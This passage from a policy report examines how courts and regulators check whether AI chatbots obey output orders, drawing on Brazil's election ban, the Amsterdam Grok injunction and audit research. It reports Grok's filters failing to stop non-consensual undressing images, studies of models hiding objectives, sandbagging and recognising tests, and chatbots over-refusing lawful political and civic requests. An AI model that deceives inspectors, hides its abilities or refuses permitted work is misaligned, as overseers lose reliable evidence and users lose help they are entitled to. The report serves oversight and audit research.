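The researchers found the court's four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest, prioritise) unclear, and no case law explained them. They treated every form of ranking as prohibited, whatever criteria the chatbot used.

Two answers from May show how broad this definition is. When the researchers asked Claude for the best presidential candidate, it declined to name one, because the choice depends on each voter's values. It then summarised the polls, beginning with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was ahead. Grok, asked who was best on crime, gave a "practical recommendation" of Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor, on the grounds that he had the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. Grok's answer breaks the rule on any reading, but a judge might well accept Claude's, which is close to what newspapers print every week.

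Perplexity falls somewhere between them. Asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, it answered in terms of who was likely to win, saying that the strongest name was Tarcísio de Freitas and that a prediction market gave him an 82.5 per cent chance. ITS Rio treats the answer as a case of Perplexity relying on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. In April, Brazil's National Monetary Council had banned trading in prediction-market contracts on elections.

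Read strictly, a ban on prioritising a candidate could apply even to the order in which a chatbot names candidates, since any list puts someone first. Suppose a chatbot never advises anyone how to vote but always names Lula before his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Its answers would comply with a ban on recommending a vote but might still violate a ban on prioritising a candidate. Alphabetical order would put Flávio Bolsonaro first, by first name or surname. But Lula is the sitting president and led several of the polls, and either fact could explain the order even if the developer had no political preference.

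Randomizing the order of candidates in each answer would remove the advantage of being listed first. Developers could easily do this in a plain list of names, but not in a summary of a poll, where the order shows who is ahead.

### Other tests, other results

Journalists found violations that are harder to dispute. For *Chatbots at the ballot box* (April 2026), the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates would be, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT offered an "honest conclusion" that the technically best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, although Freitas had already ruled out running. Lula placed between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro came last or was missing. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers depend on what users ask and do not necessarily reflect the company's views, but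 this is no defence under the ban, which applies even when users ask for a recommendation.

*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that an August study by the campaign organisation Eko found that chatbots gave false information, tailored their answers to the user and sometimes suggested candidates. The newspaper's own test found differences between the platforms. ITS Rio could not have detected tailored answers, because its new accounts had no history. A chatbot might pass a test from a new account and still steer a regular user towards the candidate who suits that user's past conversations.

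DeepSeek's results show how much the verdict on a chatbot depends on the test. In ITS Rio's May test, it ranked candidates less often than any other chatbot, and in several answers about governors it refused to recommend anyone and referred the user to the electoral courts. But a separate report in June, by a group of organisations that monitors AI in the elections, led four civil society groups to ask prosecutors to sue over DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

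A chatbot that never ranks candidates could still seriously harm a candidate by giving inaccurate answers. In March, Perplexity cited press reports or polls in 92 per cent of its answers, but 15 per cent of its answers contained invented or seriously wrong information, the highest rate of the seven products. One answer denied that Brazil would hold a presidential election in 2026. In May, Gemini mentioned official sources more often than any other product, usually by advising users to consult the electoral court at the end of an answer that had ranked the candidates. Grok said a fake photograph of Flávio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation for fraud was real, and supplied a date for the meeting.

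### The companies' compliance plans

For its first months, the ban had few procedures for enforcing it. An ordinance of 27 July, TSE (2026), then required large online services to file a compliance plan by 16 August. This requirement covers companies with more than five million monthly active users in Brazil, counted across all the services in a group. Smaller companies must file only if the court tells them to, but the ban still applies to them.

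For generative AI, a plan must describe the technical safeguards that stop the system from favouring a candidate or recommending a vote, and state how often the company tests them before and during the election period. The company chooses its methods, but its own statements are not enough as proof, and the court may order a technical audit. The detailed test results stay confidential. If a change to a service substantially affects the measures in the plan, the company must update the plan and inform the court within 48 hours. If that clause had existed in April, it would probably have covered Meta's new model.

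Eleven platforms filed plans, Mendes (2026) reports in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*. OpenAI's plan lists safeguards against favouring candidates, recommending votes and getting around the restrictions, and includes a table of test results, according to Souza (2026) in *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026*. The company added that its measures do not guarantee accurate or error-free answers, and called such a guarantee irreconcilable with the current nature of AI models.

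The error rates of filters and further training show that OpenAI is right about the technology, but the resolution makes no allowance for those errors. China's standard sets how many of 300 test questions a model may get wrong, while a single recommendation in a million answers breaks Brazil's prohibition. The ordinance is more realistic because it treats a company's targets as a way to track its efforts, not as a guarantee of results beyond its reasonable control. Companies and voters would have known far more about what the court expected if it had published a limit on errors and a fixed set of test questions.

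The plans also came late, and the court was still reviewing them on 14 September, less than three weeks before the first round. If the court asks a company for changes, the company has at least ten working days to respond, so any correction would have arrived only days before the vote.

### The prosecutor's inquiry and the October vote

Acting alone, the court could do little to a company that ignored the ban. The ordinance lets it publicly name a company that files no plan, demand the missing information directly, and bar the company from registering to carry paid election content. OpenAI accepts no political advertising, so being barred would not affect it.

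Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, a newspaper report from 5 September, says the court lacks the staff to enforce the ban and can directly sanction only Meta and Kwai, which sell election advertising and could lose their accreditation. Someone other than the court has to bring a case. The election lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP that the court could then impose a daily fine, but no rule sets the amount in advance and the company could challenge it.

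The civil society groups' July complaint prompted the electoral prosecutor's office to open an inquiry. The office asked the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Claude and Perplexity for a preliminary response to the studies. On 27 August the deputy electoral prosecutor asked the court to share what it had learned in its meetings with the companies. Meta is not on the newspaper's list of recipients, although its product had the worst score in ITS Rio's May round.

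The prosecutors' file includes work by ITS Rio, which partnered with the federal prosecution service and ran further rounds until July. It also includes a test by the legal news site JOTA, which concluded in late August that companies were breaking the rule on ranking. If the prosecutors sue, judges will have to decide what "prioritise" means, and they need not accept ITS Rio's definition. Grok's recommendation of Caiado would make a much stronger case than a percentage that includes summaries of polls.

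The court can move fast when a candidate complains. On 23 October, two days before the scheduled second round, Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva gave X and Meta 24 hours to answer a complaint from Lula's side that they were favouring accounts that supported Flávio Bolsonaro. Mendes (2026), in *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*, reports that the judge demanded information about AI, advertisements, automatic translation and how the platforms distribute content. A campaign can see for itself which accounts a platform promotes, but not what a chatbot tells millions of voters in private.

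Neisser had predicted in March that the court would not be ready for AI companies in this election. Since 2018 the court had built agreements and working contacts with the social networks, and it can have a post taken down within an hour or two. It had no such relationship with OpenAI. Fast removal would also have helped less with chatbots, because deleting one recommendation does not change the answer the next user gets.

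### What voters lose when a chatbot refuses

The safest way to comply is to refuse every question about the election. Meta AI came close to this in March and was the only product to fully meet the standard, with a perfect score for ranking. But it mentioned no official source, press report or poll in any answer. When the researchers asked who was running for president, it replied that it had found no specific information about candidates for that year.

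Claude's answer on crime in the same round began with a disclaimer that no objective answer existed. It then set out what five possible candidates had proposed or done about security and suggested comparing actual violence rates in the states they had governed. A voter could use that information to reach a decision, and a refusal would withhold it. But a cautious lawyer would tell the company to block the answer, because it lists the candidates in an order and describes some less favorably than others.

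Refusal also favors the president, whose name and record people already know, over challengers, who lose a chance to be discovered. But the longer answers did little for outsiders. In May, few of the chatbots mentioned the candidates of the small parties Popular Unity, PSTU and PCO, because the lists followed the polls. Requiring chatbots to name every registered candidate would help these parties more than forbidding ranking.

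DeepSeek's refusals in May were a reasonable compromise. The chatbot didn't recommend anyone, but it suggested comparing the candidates' programmes and told the user where to look. This takes the voter a few minutes, but it works less well for someone who cannot easily read a long manifesto and may have turned to a chatbot for that reason.

The Netherlands issued a warning instead of a ban. Eight days before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority advised voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four chatbots with voter profiles and found that in 56 per cent of cases they ranked either Geert Wilders's PVV or the GreenLeft–Labour alliance first. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

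This is better evidence of harm than ITS Rio's because it compares the advice with what the voter wanted. A chatbot that lists candidates in order of poll standing may not mislead anyone, but one that tells a Christian Democrat to vote for Wilders's party has given bad advice. The Dutch authority did not object to voting advice as such. Dutch voters have long used online questionnaires that match their views to party programmes by a published method. Brazil's wording would prevent an AI company from offering even a well-tested tool of that kind, since the tool would have to suggest a party.

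The Dutch warning was not binding, and some voters probably ignored it. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that about one person in ten in his study of that election was likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. He also expects voters to treat chatbots as neutral and to read their answers less critically. In April, the Brazilian candidate Flávio Bolsonaro urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is".

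## How anyone can check that an order has been obeyed

The researchers in Brazil could only question the chatbots and count the answers. A judge in Amsterdam had to decide how much weight to give that kind of evidence. xAI told the court that it had already fixed Grok, and a Dutch foundation produced a new example to show that it had not.

### What the Amsterdam court banned

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit any picture on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over the following 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and the two companies that run X.

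On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent (Amsterdam District Court, 2026). A second ban covers child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, including images of children who do not exist. The companies that run X may not offer Grok on the platform while it violates these bans, though only the undressing ban applies to X Corp, the American company. Each of the three defendants owes €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

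The first ban depends on where the person in the picture lives, so a filter that applied only to users in the Netherlands would not satisfy it. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI must switch the function off worldwide, because Grok does not check where people live. That is probably right in practice, and it means a Dutch inspector would need to know what Grok does for users in Canada or Japan.

### Who had to prove what

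xAI said it had strengthened its protection of minors on 4 January, partly with filters that reject certain kinds of request. By 20 January it had also restricted images of real people in revealing clothing, for users everywhere. On 6 March its lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still produce the illegal images. Three days later, on the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. Grok never checked whether he had agreed.

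The judge required Offlimits only to raise reasonable doubt about the filters. The defendants then had to show that the filters worked, and they failed. They had described measures for Grok on X and on its website but apparently not for the separate app. They reported that Grok on X refused Offlimits' requests when they repeated them, but the judge considered this insufficient. They had also never tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such tests are illegal, so they had little basis for saying that Grok could not produce child abuse images.

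This division of the burden of proof was sensible, since only xAI had the filters, logs and results of its own tests. The judge also treated xAI's argument that no company can guarantee perfect prevention as inconsistent with its assurances. That was less convincing, because a developer can truthfully say that its filter stops nearly everything and that no filter stops everything. But xAI had claimed much more than "nearly everything", and the judgment contains no failure rate from either side.

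The judge was right to give little weight to the refusals. If a request succeeds one time in ten, someone has to try it 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

No appeal or penalty payment appears to have become public by early December 2026. If Offlimits claims a penalty and xAI disputes it, Offlimits will have to prove the violation, which is a heavier burden than it had in March. The order requires xAI to explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied, but gives Offlimits no right to inspect the filters.

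A company's own account can also leave out a major risk. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

### What a clean test can show

Offlimits reports a black-box test, which uses only a system's answers. The test was a search for a request that would produce a violation, and it found one. This proves that a violation is possible but doesn't show how often violations happen, which a court needs to know to judge whether a repair has worked.

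Let p be the share of answers that violate an order. If the answers are independent, the chance that a test of n answers finds no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An inspector wants a system with an unacceptable rate to pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So if n answers contain no violation, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. The last column of the table applies this limit to a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day.

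| Answers tested, all clean | True rate is below | Violations a day that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Small tests are therefore weak evidence that an order has been obeyed. After a dozen clean answers, roughly what each chatbot gave in one round of the Brazilian study, a model could still be producing the banned content in as many as 22 per cent of its answers.

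A regulator can collect 300,000 answers cheaply, but nobody will read them all, so a classifier can sort them first. If the classifier misses one violation in ten, the regulator needs about 333,000 answers to make up for it. If it also wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of lawful answers, people have to read around 170 false alarms, which takes an afternoon.

For an order about one person, a smaller test can achieve as much. In the earlier filtering example, 20,000 of the 10 million daily answers mention the claimant, and these include all the violations. A hundred violations a day would be 0.5 per cent of those 20,000 answers, and finding no violations in a sample of 600 is enough to rule out a higher rate. Finding none in 300,000 answers about the claimant would rule out more than one violation every five days.

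A test that allows no violations will also fail many good systems. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a chatbot violates the order no more than once in 100,000 answers, and its true rate is one in a million. The chatbot still has a 26 per cent chance of failing, because it may produce at least one violation in 300,000 answers. If the inspector instead collects about 474,000 answers and allows one violation, the claimant gets the same guarantee and the chatbot fails only about 8 per cent of the time.

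### Which questions to ask

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask. An inspector who asks "Who funds Campact?" 300,000 times learns how the model answers that question, but little about how it answers others. If one wording in a thousand reliably brings back the false claim, a test with 1,000 different wordings has a 37 per cent chance of missing all of those that do, however often the inspector repeats each question.

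Even a large sample may contain few questions from a small group of users. If 2 per cent of users write in Turkish, a random sample of 300,000 questions contains about 6,000 Turkish ones. Finding no banned content in the answers then shows only that the rate of such content for Turkish speakers is below 1 in 2,000. For an order that matters mainly to one community, the inspector should test that community's language separately.

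Real conversations from the developer's logs are the best source of test questions. An inspector without them has to guess what users would ask, and lawyers tend to write tidy, complete questions, while users misspell names, ask follow-up questions and paste in half an article. Compliance with the ban in Amsterdam is also difficult to test because the test pictures should resemble the photographs people upload, and the people in them have to consent.

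A test result holds only for the system that the inspector tested. Meta AI's refusals in Brazil disappeared when Meta replaced the model. A new system prompt or filter can have the same effect, and a chatbot with web search can change its answers after someone else publishes a page. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. A judge who grants that request will have to decide who repeats the tests after each update. The tester also needs new questions each time, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass.

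### What inspectors can learn from inside the company

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model's answers alone can mislead an auditor. They recommend giving auditors access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

An inspector with Grok's weights could switch off its filter and ask about Campact again. If the model repeated the false claim, the public would be protected only while the filter worked. The inspector could also briefly train a copy of the model on related material, as researchers do to test whether unlearning has removed a fact or only suppressed it.

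Filter rules and system prompts are easier to read than weights and often more useful. They would show at once whether the company blocks only a false sentence or every answer containing a name. Someone without access to them would have to ask the model many questions to tell the difference, and could easily mistake a block for a technical fault. Logs show how many times the filter has acted, and checking a sample of those cases gives the share of blocked answers that were lawful.

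*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) supports the case for deeper access. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. One failed team is thin evidence, and the successful teams also relied heavily on the training data, which companies guard closely.

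Taylor and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second team tried to identify them. Questioning the models did not work, because the deceptive ones imitated weaker models well. Methods that examined the models' internal calculations looked more promising but raised false alarms. Further training revealed the hidden abilities more reliably, but it could also improve honest models, so better performance did not prove deception.

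*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes several levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The lower levels would be enough for most output orders. The Hamburg court valued the whole Campact dispute at €10,000, which would not pay for even a modest audit. A regulator could spread the cost by checking all the orders against a developer together.

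Companies object that auditors could leak the weights, and users' conversations are private. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or through an interface that lets them run tests without copying the model. An inspector could search the logs in the same way and take away only totals and the few answers that seem to violate the order.

The European Commission can already demand access to very large platforms' algorithms and inspect their offices. It opened its investigation of Grok on X on 26 January 2026, and in early December Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

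### Why removal is harder to prove

Anyone can test whether a developer has obeyed an order to suppress a claim by sampling the model's answers. Compliance with an order to remove training data is harder to check, because it depends on how the developer made the model, and the finished weights are poor evidence of that.

Thudi and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. In each training step, the developer takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. If two examples would change a weight by 2 and 4, it moves by 3. Two other examples that would change it by 1 and 5 also move it by 3.

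Thudi and colleagues took batches that contained a particular example and found other batches, without that example, that produced almost the same training step in small image-recognition models. A developer could replace batches this way throughout its training record. The record would then appear to show that the model had never used the example, although the model had not changed. They conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights alone, and that an auditor has to check the process that produced them.

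Baluta and colleagues (2023) dispute part of this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They found that the substitute batches give a slightly different step, and that these differences grow during training until the final models are visibly different. An auditor who demanded an exact match would therefore catch the forgery. But leading developers train on thousands of chips, where honest repetitions of the same calculation often differ slightly. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some difference, which a forger can exploit.

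An audit would require the developer to save its data batches, its code and regular copies of the weights during training. The developer would also publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of these files, so that any later changes could be detected. The auditor would then pick training steps at random and recompute them. If the developer has falsified 1 per cent of the steps and recomputing a falsified step always exposes it, checking 300 steps gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A model trained without these records cannot be audited this way afterwards.

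People also have trouble proving from a model's answers that a company trained it on their data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) points out that a statistical test requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the data, and nobody has that second model for comparison. The paper suggests planting a randomly chosen string in a text before publishing it. If a model later assigns that string a much higher probability than similar random strings, its developer almost certainly trained on the text. This doesn't help someone who discovers the problem after training, or someone whose complaint, like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, is about something the model made up.

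### When a system treats inspectors differently

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify city officials and show them a fake version of its app. A chatbot company could identify inspectors and give them different answers with much less effort, because every question comes with an account and an internet address.

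Before the hearing in Amsterdam, xAI's lawyers asked Offlimits for the account it had used, the exact requests, the dates and the results. Engineers need those details to fix the fault, but a company could also use them to block only that account or those requests and then report that the test no longer worked. A claimant can guard against this by handing over half of its examples and keeping the rest for the next test.

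The model may also recognise a test even when nobody at the company intends to cheat. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less accurately than people. Newer models are probably better at it. If a model refuses more often when a question looks like a test, the inspector will undercount violations.

Inspectors can make their tests harder to spot by using ordinary paid accounts in several countries and questions copied from real users. They can then compare the answers with a random sample from the company's logs. If violations are much more common in the logs, either the test questions were unrepresentative or the system responds differently to testers.

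*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for a related problem. Many companies offer access to Meta's open-weight Llama models, but customers cannot see what is running. The paper compared answers from 31 such services with answers from the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 services gave answers from a measurably different distribution. The method shows that something differs but not what, and it needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for Grok or ChatGPT.

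A hash of the weights would prove that an inspector had examined the same file as last month, but not that users' questions go to that file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text can miss the substitution of one model for another when the change is subtle or deliberately disguised. The paper also discusses chips with a protected area that can certify which program is running. Such a certificate would also have to cover the filter, the system prompt and the search tool, since each can change an answer on its own.

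### Secret orders

When a government publishes an order, inspectors know what to look for. If it secretly tells a developer to avoid a subject, the public has to discover both the subject and the change in the model's output.

Comparing a chatbot's answers across countries is fairly easy once somebody suspects a particular subject. Suppose that 40 per cent of its answers about a protest mention police violence when the user is in Germany, but only 30 per cent do when the user is in the country where the protest happened. A researcher who collected about 350 answers from each country would detect a difference of that size four times out of five. Checking is much harder when nobody knows which subjects to test. A researcher who compares 10,000 subjects at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold can expect about 500 false alarms even if no government has interfered. A stricter threshold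 reduces the false alarms but requires more answers on every subject.

The comparison also cannot detect an order that the company applies worldwide. In that case, the researcher needs an older version of the chatbot, a rival product or, as in the study of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The older version may no longer be available, and a rival's answers may differ for many reasons besides the order.

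Even a clear difference does not prove that there was an order. The company may have changed its own policy or search provider, or the local press may cover the event differently. Only records or a witness can show whether there was one. American companies that receive secret demands for user data are allowed to publish how many they get, in broad ranges. A similar rule for orders about model output would at least let the public know that some exist. Copies of published orders could go to an archive such as Lumen, which already collects requests to remove online material. Neither measure would work where the government also controls the company's disclosures.

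### No violations, or reasonable effort

The Amsterdam order allows no violations. The judge reasoned that xAI would pay nothing if it had made the images impossible to generate, as it claimed. This helps victims, because one screenshot can prove a breach and they do not have to understand how the filter works. A strict rule is also easier to defend for sexual images of real people than for text, since each image can do serious harm.

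The daily penalty suits this technology badly, though, because xAI owes the same amount for one illegal image in a day as for 10,000. Suppose Grok received 10 million relevant requests a day and let through one in 10 million. It would still commit at least one violation on about 63 per cent of days. If Offlimits could prove all of them, xAI would reach the €10 million limit in about 160 days, while a company with no filter would reach it in 100. A penalty that rose with the number of violations would reward the better filter.

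A Dutch court can reduce or cancel a penalty when compliance is impossible. The Benelux Court of Justice, which interprets these provisions, has held that compliance counts as impossible when it would be unreasonable to expect more effort and care than the party has already shown. xAI's argument about perfect prevention might therefore do better in a dispute over payment than it did in March, if the company could document its efforts.

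EU lawmakers chose a standard of reasonable effort from the start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system built for another purpose falls under the ban only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

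The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under this text, xAI's report that Grok refused the repeated requests would matter more, because a single successful request may not be reproducible. The law also partly solves the problem that tests can themselves be illegal. Its recitals list compliance checks among the legitimate uses that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent, where national law provides a defence.

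"Sufficiently" sets no numerical threshold, and almost all the evidence about a company's efforts is inside the company. A claimant can enforce a ban on all violations with a screenshot, but enforcing a duty of reasonable effort requires someone to see the filters, test results and repair records. Some countries are not ready for that. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, a week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

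A court could combine the useful parts of each standard. The order would set a maximum rate of violations, name an independent tester and require a new test after each update. It would also limit the share of lawful answers that the developer may block, as China's standard does with refusals, and set a short deadline for fixing any reported failure that the tester can reproduce. For child abuse images, a court could reasonably require the developer to switch the function off until it has fixed the failure. An association like Campact needs much less. If the court allowed one false answer in 1,000 about the association's funding, an expert could confirm compliance by checking 3,000 answers and finding none false, at a cost that would be reasonable even in a €10,000 dispute.

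## Whether tools built for lawful orders end up used for political control

A developer that builds a precise filter to protect Campact's reputation will still have it if a government later asks for the same protection for a president. This concern combines three claims that need different evidence, though critics of output orders often treat them as one. The technical claim is that methods for suppressing a libel work equally well on a political fact. The legal claim is that a power granted for one purpose comes to be used for others. The cross-border claim is that one state's limits also change what people in other countries can read.

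### The same methods for any target

Ball and Hackemann compare alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI system follow human intentions and values, to nuclear physics, which produced both power stations and bombs. When training a model to refuse questions, for example, an engineer can replace questions about explosives with questions about a massacre and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

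Their comparison of the three stages of control also covers who could misuse each one. Filtering the training data takes a lot of expertise and access to the whole training process, so only a developer, or a state with power over one, can do it. Fine-tuning requires the weights, so companies that adapt an open-weight model can do it too. Run-time controls require little skill and can take effect at once, which suits a government that wants to act quickly. They are also the easiest to notice. For example, Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese chatbot Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

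Better safety tools could make censorship easier for users to tolerate. A crude keyword list makes mistakes that annoy users and alert them to the censorship, and a more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes.

Ball and Hackemann reject the view that alignment research should stop, because unsafe chatbots have reportedly contributed to suicides and could help criminals and terrorists. People who hold that view might argue that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. They might also welcome ways around a chatbot's safeguards, much as people in repressive countries welcome software that gets past internet blocks.

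Filters and refusal training let a government have a capable chatbot for its schools and factories that avoids criticising the ruling party. Banning foreign models, as China has, doesn't provide such a chatbot, so the option of a ban doesn't show that the warning is exaggerated. Critics might also argue that courts in democracies can stop abuses, but Ball and Hackemann reply that courts help only where the rule of law is strong and the state can check what a model does.

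The technical claim is therefore correct, and Chinese companies already use all three stages. But this is little evidence that court orders help spread the methods. Chinese engineers could read about them in published research long before a Hamburg court issued the Campact injunction over Grok, which gave them no new technical information.

### What ten models refused

If safety methods now serve political control, the refusals of Chinese models should reflect the government's political concerns and not just general caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 lawful, peaceful requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, covering 18 policy topics such as pensions and voter identification. Some asked for help organising other people, such as for a petition or a strike, while others asked for help with research or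 writing to do alone. Half of all the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it.

Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns. Only the place names and the word for the government changed. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and their classifications closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

| Models | Requests about China refused | About a foreign democracy | About invented towns | Requests to organise others refused | Solo tasks refused |
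|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese model Kimi helped plan a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and directed the user to official channels. General caution about sensitive subjects can't explain the difference, because the rest of the request was the same.

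The Chinese models' refusal rate also rose more when a request asked for help with organising (27.1 percentage points) than when it opposed the government (15.0). Even when requests supported the government, the models refused 53.7 per cent of those that involved organising, compared with 23.6 per cent of solo tasks. Organising a harmless community event, such as a book drive for a library, raised the rate by only 8 points. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated complaints but deleted posts that could bring people together.

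The chatbots were stricter than that research would predict, since they also refused 42 per cent of solo tasks that criticised a government. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused to classify correctly identified solo criticism 95.2 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because a forbidden answer could harm them more than an unnecessary refusal. If so, a more accurate classifier would not make these companies more tolerant, because they already ignore a distinction their models can make.

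The models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23 per cent of their political replies in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. A test that counts only open refusals would miss these replies, as well as anything DeepSeek-R1 includes in its reasoning but leaves out of its answer.

Some of the results do not clearly point to Chinese censorship. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests. But randomly assigning nationalities to the models would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models.

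The published rates imply that the American models also refused about 45 per cent of the requests to organise something in China, and almost no others. They may have refused in order to protect the user, since organising a strike in Guangzhou can lead to prison. The study can't establish this, or show which part of the Chinese models' behaviour comes from regulation, safety training or the text they learned from. Still, Chinese law requires providers to suppress political content, so regulation is the most likely explanation for much of the 86 per cent.

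### Refusals that no state is known to have ordered

A high refusal rate alone is poor evidence of state control. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 3,600 political prompts. Half came from tweets that Twitter had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. The other half came from questions sensitive in China, rewritten to fit six countries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta, refused the most, at 63 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused 39 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 37 per cent.

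The researchers then replaced each prompt with a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. They counted refusals as censorship because the new questions no longer asked for anything harmful. By that measure, Qwen's censorship rate was 4.8 per cent, lower than GPT-4o's 7 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 27 per cent, but this excludes the 87 per cent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Counting all replies, it refused only about 3 per cent of the questions.

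This test is easy to pass, because a model can agree to discuss Tibet and then refuse the first real question about it. Qwen's low score therefore doesn't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues also conclude that refusals do not differ by country, although the models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often.

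Ball and Hackemann's most useful result comes from Llama 3.1 8B. When they mathematically erased the concept of politics from the model's internal calculations but kept the rest of each prompt, its refusals fell from 63 to 15 per cent. No state is known to have ordered Meta to make this model avoid politics. Ordinary safety training may have caused the refusals, which would support the technical claim in a way they do not emphasise, by showing that a developer can restrict political speech without meaning to.

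### German deadlines in other countries' laws

Evidence on the legal claim goes back further, because states made similar demands of social networks before they made them of AI developers. In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which EU rules have since largely replaced. It required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and less obviously illegal ones within seven days, with fines of up to €50 million.

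*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) described similar laws and proposals in 13 countries, including Malaysia. When Malaysia adopted a law against fake news in April 2018, the responsible minister defended it by saying that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law", although the German law did not specifically cover fake news. That same month, a Malaysian court convicted a man over a video in which he said the police had taken 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they had taken eight. Malaysia repealed the law after a change of government.

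*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) added 11 countries to an earlier list of those with laws resembling Germany's NetzDG, bringing the total to 25. The list includes countries whether or not they copied the German law. Of the 11 new countries, four referred to it, two had an indirect link to it and five had no direct link. Kenya, which was on the earlier list, issued its guidelines shortly after Germany presented the bill and did not cite it publicly.

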